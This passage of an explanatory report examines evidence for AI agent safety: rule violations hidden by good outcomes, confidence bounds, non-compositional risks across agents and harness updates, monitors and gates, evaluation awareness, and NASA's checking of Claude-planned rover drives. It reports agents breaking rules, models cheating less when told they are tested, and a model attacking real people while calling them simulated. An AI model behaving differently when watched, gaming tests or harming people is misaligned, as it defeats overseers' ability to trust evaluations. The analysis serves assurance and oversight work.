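Nor did the replay show how the agent behaves after a refusal. It might explain the problem to the customer, try another tool, or claim to have restored the line. Every recorded step after the refused call belongs to a system without a gate, just as the CSP check on Curiosity did not cover a rover whose monitor discards commands. Huang therefore keeps separate entries for the two systems:

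| Obligation | System | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the line's record before restoring it | Without gate | No violation in 83 applicable runs | Established on the test suite |
| No restoration after a record of an ended contract | Without gate | 30 violations in 32 applicable runs | Addressed, not established |
| No restoration after a record of an ended contract | With gate | The gate refuses such calls | Established exactly, under the three assumptions |
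| The other 19 rules | With gate | No runs | Addressed, no evidence |
| No restoration after a contract has really ended | Both | Nothing records the true state | Unaddressed |
| A limit on the probability of breaking any rule | Both | No valid estimate | Unaddressed |

An operator who installed the gate but kept citing the old test results for the other 19 rules would be combining evidence about two different systems.

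### Good outcomes and broken rules

Developers usually measure an agent by its success rate, and it is tempting to use a low failure rate as evidence that the agent follows the rules. Let $F$ be the event that a run fails the outcome check, and $V$ the event that it violates a rule. Violations either occur in failed runs or in runs that pass, so

$$P(V) \;\leq\; P(F) + P(V \text{ and not } F)$$

Evidence about outcomes limits only the first term, so if the second is unknown, $P(V)$ can be anything up to 1, even for an agent that never fails. On the phone company's tasks, 160 of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check broke at least one rule other than the formatting rule.

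A better model would not necessarily close this gap. A new agent could succeed at every task but still restore every line with an ended contract. Its failure rate would be zero, but it would break the ended-contract rule in about 7 percent of runs. Training it to pass the outcome check would not discourage this, because the check accepts those runs.

The warning monitor has the same weakness because it learned from outcomes. It caught 161 of the 231 failed runs but none of the 30 violations of the ended-contract rule. When Huang trained it on violations of that rule instead, it caught 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

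The outcome check and the monitor also agree more often than chance would predict. They flagged 161 runs in common, compared with about 93 expected if they were independent. Because the monitor learned to imitate the outcome check, Huang counts the two as one source of evidence rather than as two sources confirming each other.

### Zero violations in 114 tasks

Huang records seven of the 20 rules as established on the test suite because they had no violations. This is a low standard, since one applicable run without a violation would be enough. Support for a claim about future runs depends on the number of independent tests, which is smaller than it looks.

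The rule that a message may contain at most one tool call applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be 0.66 percent. But the four attempts at each task are likely to have similar results, so Huang counts only the 114 tasks as independent, which raises the bound to 2.6 percent. More attempts at the same tasks would not lower this bound. The evidence is weaker for rules that apply less often. The 83 runs in which the agent read a line's record before restoring it could come from as few as 21 tasks, which would make the bound about 13 percent.

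Even these figures assume that future tasks will resemble those in the benchmark, which were written to test agents. Real customers will bring a different mix of problems, so Huang does not enter the 2.6 percent in the ledger as a risk bound for the deployed system. For the same reason, an engineer could not validly use such figures in a union bound to add up the risks of several rules.

The bound also applies only to the rule as written. In 181 applicable runs, the agent never violated the rule that it must check a customer's usage before selling a top-up. One of those was the run in which the agent checked the usage twice, found plenty of data left, and sold the top-up anyway.

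### Safe agents that are unsafe together

The phone company had one agent. When several agents work together, showing that each is safe separately does not establish that the group is safe, as *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves.

The proof represents an agent as a set of capabilities. A rule makes further capabilities available only when all its prerequisites are present. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is the set that results from applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

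Three capabilities are enough for a counterexample. Let $u_1$ be reading customers' private records, $u_2$ sending email outside the company, and $f$ the forbidden capability of sending private records to strangers. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together make $f$ available. Then

$$\textrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \textrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \textrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

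An agent that can only read the records is safe on its own, and so is one that can only send email. If the two can exchange messages, together they can leak the records without either one malfunctioning.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of this effect, and presents the contribution as a precise treatment of it for AI agents. Of 900 recorded runs of tool-using agents, 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such dependencies are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often they are dangerous.

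Contracts can still be composed under Spera's theorem, provided they state the property the whole system needs. Spera writes that an architecture which validates components individually and then composes them has no formal guarantee of safety. This is true if the validation checks only whether each agent could do harm alone, but a composition rule requires more. Suppose the first agent guarantees that it removes private data from everything it passes on. The second assumes that its inputs contain no private data, and guarantees that it emails only what it receives. A rule for contracts that hold at every moment, like those in ScenicProver, can then establish that no private record leaves the company. In Spera's model, the dangerous rule cannot apply under these contracts, because the second agent never receives the records.

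But people would write these contracts only if they had already thought of the leak. Spera's method helps because it calculates every capability a group of agents could reach, and the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. The method still needs a complete list of rules, and a forbidden capability that nobody listed will not trigger a warning.

For operators who combine agents often, Spera suggests preparing a list of minimal unsafe sets in advance. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of these sets. Checking whether a set belongs on the list takes little time, although Spera mistakenly classifies the problem as computationally hard. An engineer can calculate the set's closure, then recalculate it with each member removed in turn. The approach is difficult because the list can become enormous. For a fixed group of agents, an engineer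 can skip the list and calculate one closure for the whole group.

How agents exchange information can matter, as well as what they can do. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents with different roles take turns discussing invented credit applications. Changing only the agents' order moved the approval rate by at least 14 percentage points, even with the larger models. The models were older open ones, so the size of the effect may differ with newer models. An assurance case should still include the agents' order in its description of the system.

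### Updates to the software around the model

A single agent can also become unsafe through a combination of changes. The software around a language model, often called its harness, includes stored memories, prompts, reusable procedures and tools. Some agents update their own harnesses as they gain experience. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether updates that are safe separately remain safe together.

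Their introductory example has the same structure as Spera's. One update to the prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised people. Another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. A standing rule lets authorised people use the accounts. With only the first update, Bob has no account to use, and with only the second, he has no authorisation. After both, he can use the account, although nobody decided to allow it.

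They ran an agent based on Qwen3-32B in four configurations: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only the cases in which the agent was safe in the first three configurations and could still do its task with either update alone. They also examined the agent's actions to confirm that any violation came from combining the updates.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
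|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In each of the 18 unsafe triples, every update was safe on its own and every pair was safe, so testing all pairs would have missed these failures. The percentages differ widely because the benchmarks use different tasks and ways of choosing pairs. These percentages do not measure how often such failures occur in practice.

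Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical. With 20 stored items in each of three parts of the harness, there are $3 \times 20^2 + 20^3 = 9{,}200$ combinations that take one item from each of two or three parts. One new item adds $21^2 - 1 = 440$ more. Each combination also has to be tested on every task, because a dangerous combination may show up only when a task uses all its items.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts which items might interact and checks an action only when it uses all the items in a predicted or previously observed combination. It checked 20 to 34 percent of actions and reduced the 43 unsafe pairs to three, while a program that checked every action missed one unsafe pair. Zhang and colleagues' monitor relies on a language model to choose the combinations, so its results count as test results rather than an exact guarantee.

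A gate is simpler for some of these failures. A gate that checked every access against a fixed list of who may use which account would stop Bob, no matter which updates led to the attempt. Someone would have to keep the list where the agent's updates cannot change it. A gate only works for harms that people can describe in advance as forbidden calls.

The experiment also supports Huang's strict definition of a system. If an agent rewrites its own memory every day, last week's tests were run on a different system. The operator can repeat the tests, restrict the updates, or rely on gates and contracts that hold for every version.

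### Models that suspect a test

Test results also lose value if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. In 96 percent of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

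Suppose a team runs 1,000 tests without a failure. If the tests represented deployment, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3 percent. But suppose the model identifies 960 of the runs as possible tests and might behave better in all of them than it otherwise would. Only the other 40 runs then provide evidence about how it acts when it does not identify a possible test, and the upper bound rises to 7.2 percent. Even this bound is optimistic, because those 40 runs may differ from ordinary use in other ways.

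This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then act exactly as it would otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a closer measurement from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states examined records of its behaviour, and in 43 percent of them a judge linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much these choices changed, or in which direction.

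Two small studies suggest that the direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs, down from 34 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. If the result holds up, a team could measure a cheating rate of 7 or 34 percent for the same model, depending on how obvious the test is.

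*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports the opposite pattern. The study compared decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, when an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and false descriptions had opposite effects. A model may therefore fail a test because it has guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

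An assessor therefore cannot correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI has started to track the difference between tests and real use directly, which seems a better approach for systems already in use. But this tracking provides no evidence before the first deployment, when a regulator most needs it.

A model's belief that it is in a test does not excuse bad behaviour. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat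 such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An assurance case should therefore give full weight to failures when the model suspects it is being tested, and less weight to successes under the same conditions.

The invalid reasons are also a problem for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It is now common for one language model to monitor another this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Huang's support check similarly relies on the recorded text as an account of the agent's reasons.

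The gate's guarantee holds whether or not the model treats the situation as a test, because the gate is a separate program whose own rule blocks restoring any line with an ended contract.

### Checking each plan before a drive

A gate examines one call at a time, but in some settings engineers can examine a whole plan before the agent carries it out. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another world. It covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover.

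Human drivers normally plan a rover's route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and chose the waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Claude ran on Earth, and the rover's existing navigation system steered around obstacles between waypoints.

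The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, and Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way. The engineers also reviewed the routes themselves and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely.

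The 500,000 variables are details of a simulation, not separate tests, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Two successful drives are very weak evidence about Claude's planning. If each plan had the same independent chance of failing, the upper bound on that chance would be 78 percent at 95 percent confidence.

For these drives, however, the engineers only needed evidence that the two plans were safe, not that Claude was reliable in general. They could get that evidence without knowing how Claude had produced the plans or whether it suspected a test. Its quality depends on how well the simulation models the ground and on what the reviewers can see. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out, and a simulation that treated loose sand as firm would approve a route into another sand trap.

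This approach takes time and skilled people. JPL's engineers estimate that planning with Claude will halve the time they spend on routes, so the checking need not cancel out the benefit. The rover can wait for a review because it already waits for instructions from Earth. But the phone company's agent decides during a conversation, and checking every reply by hand would remove most of the reason for having it.
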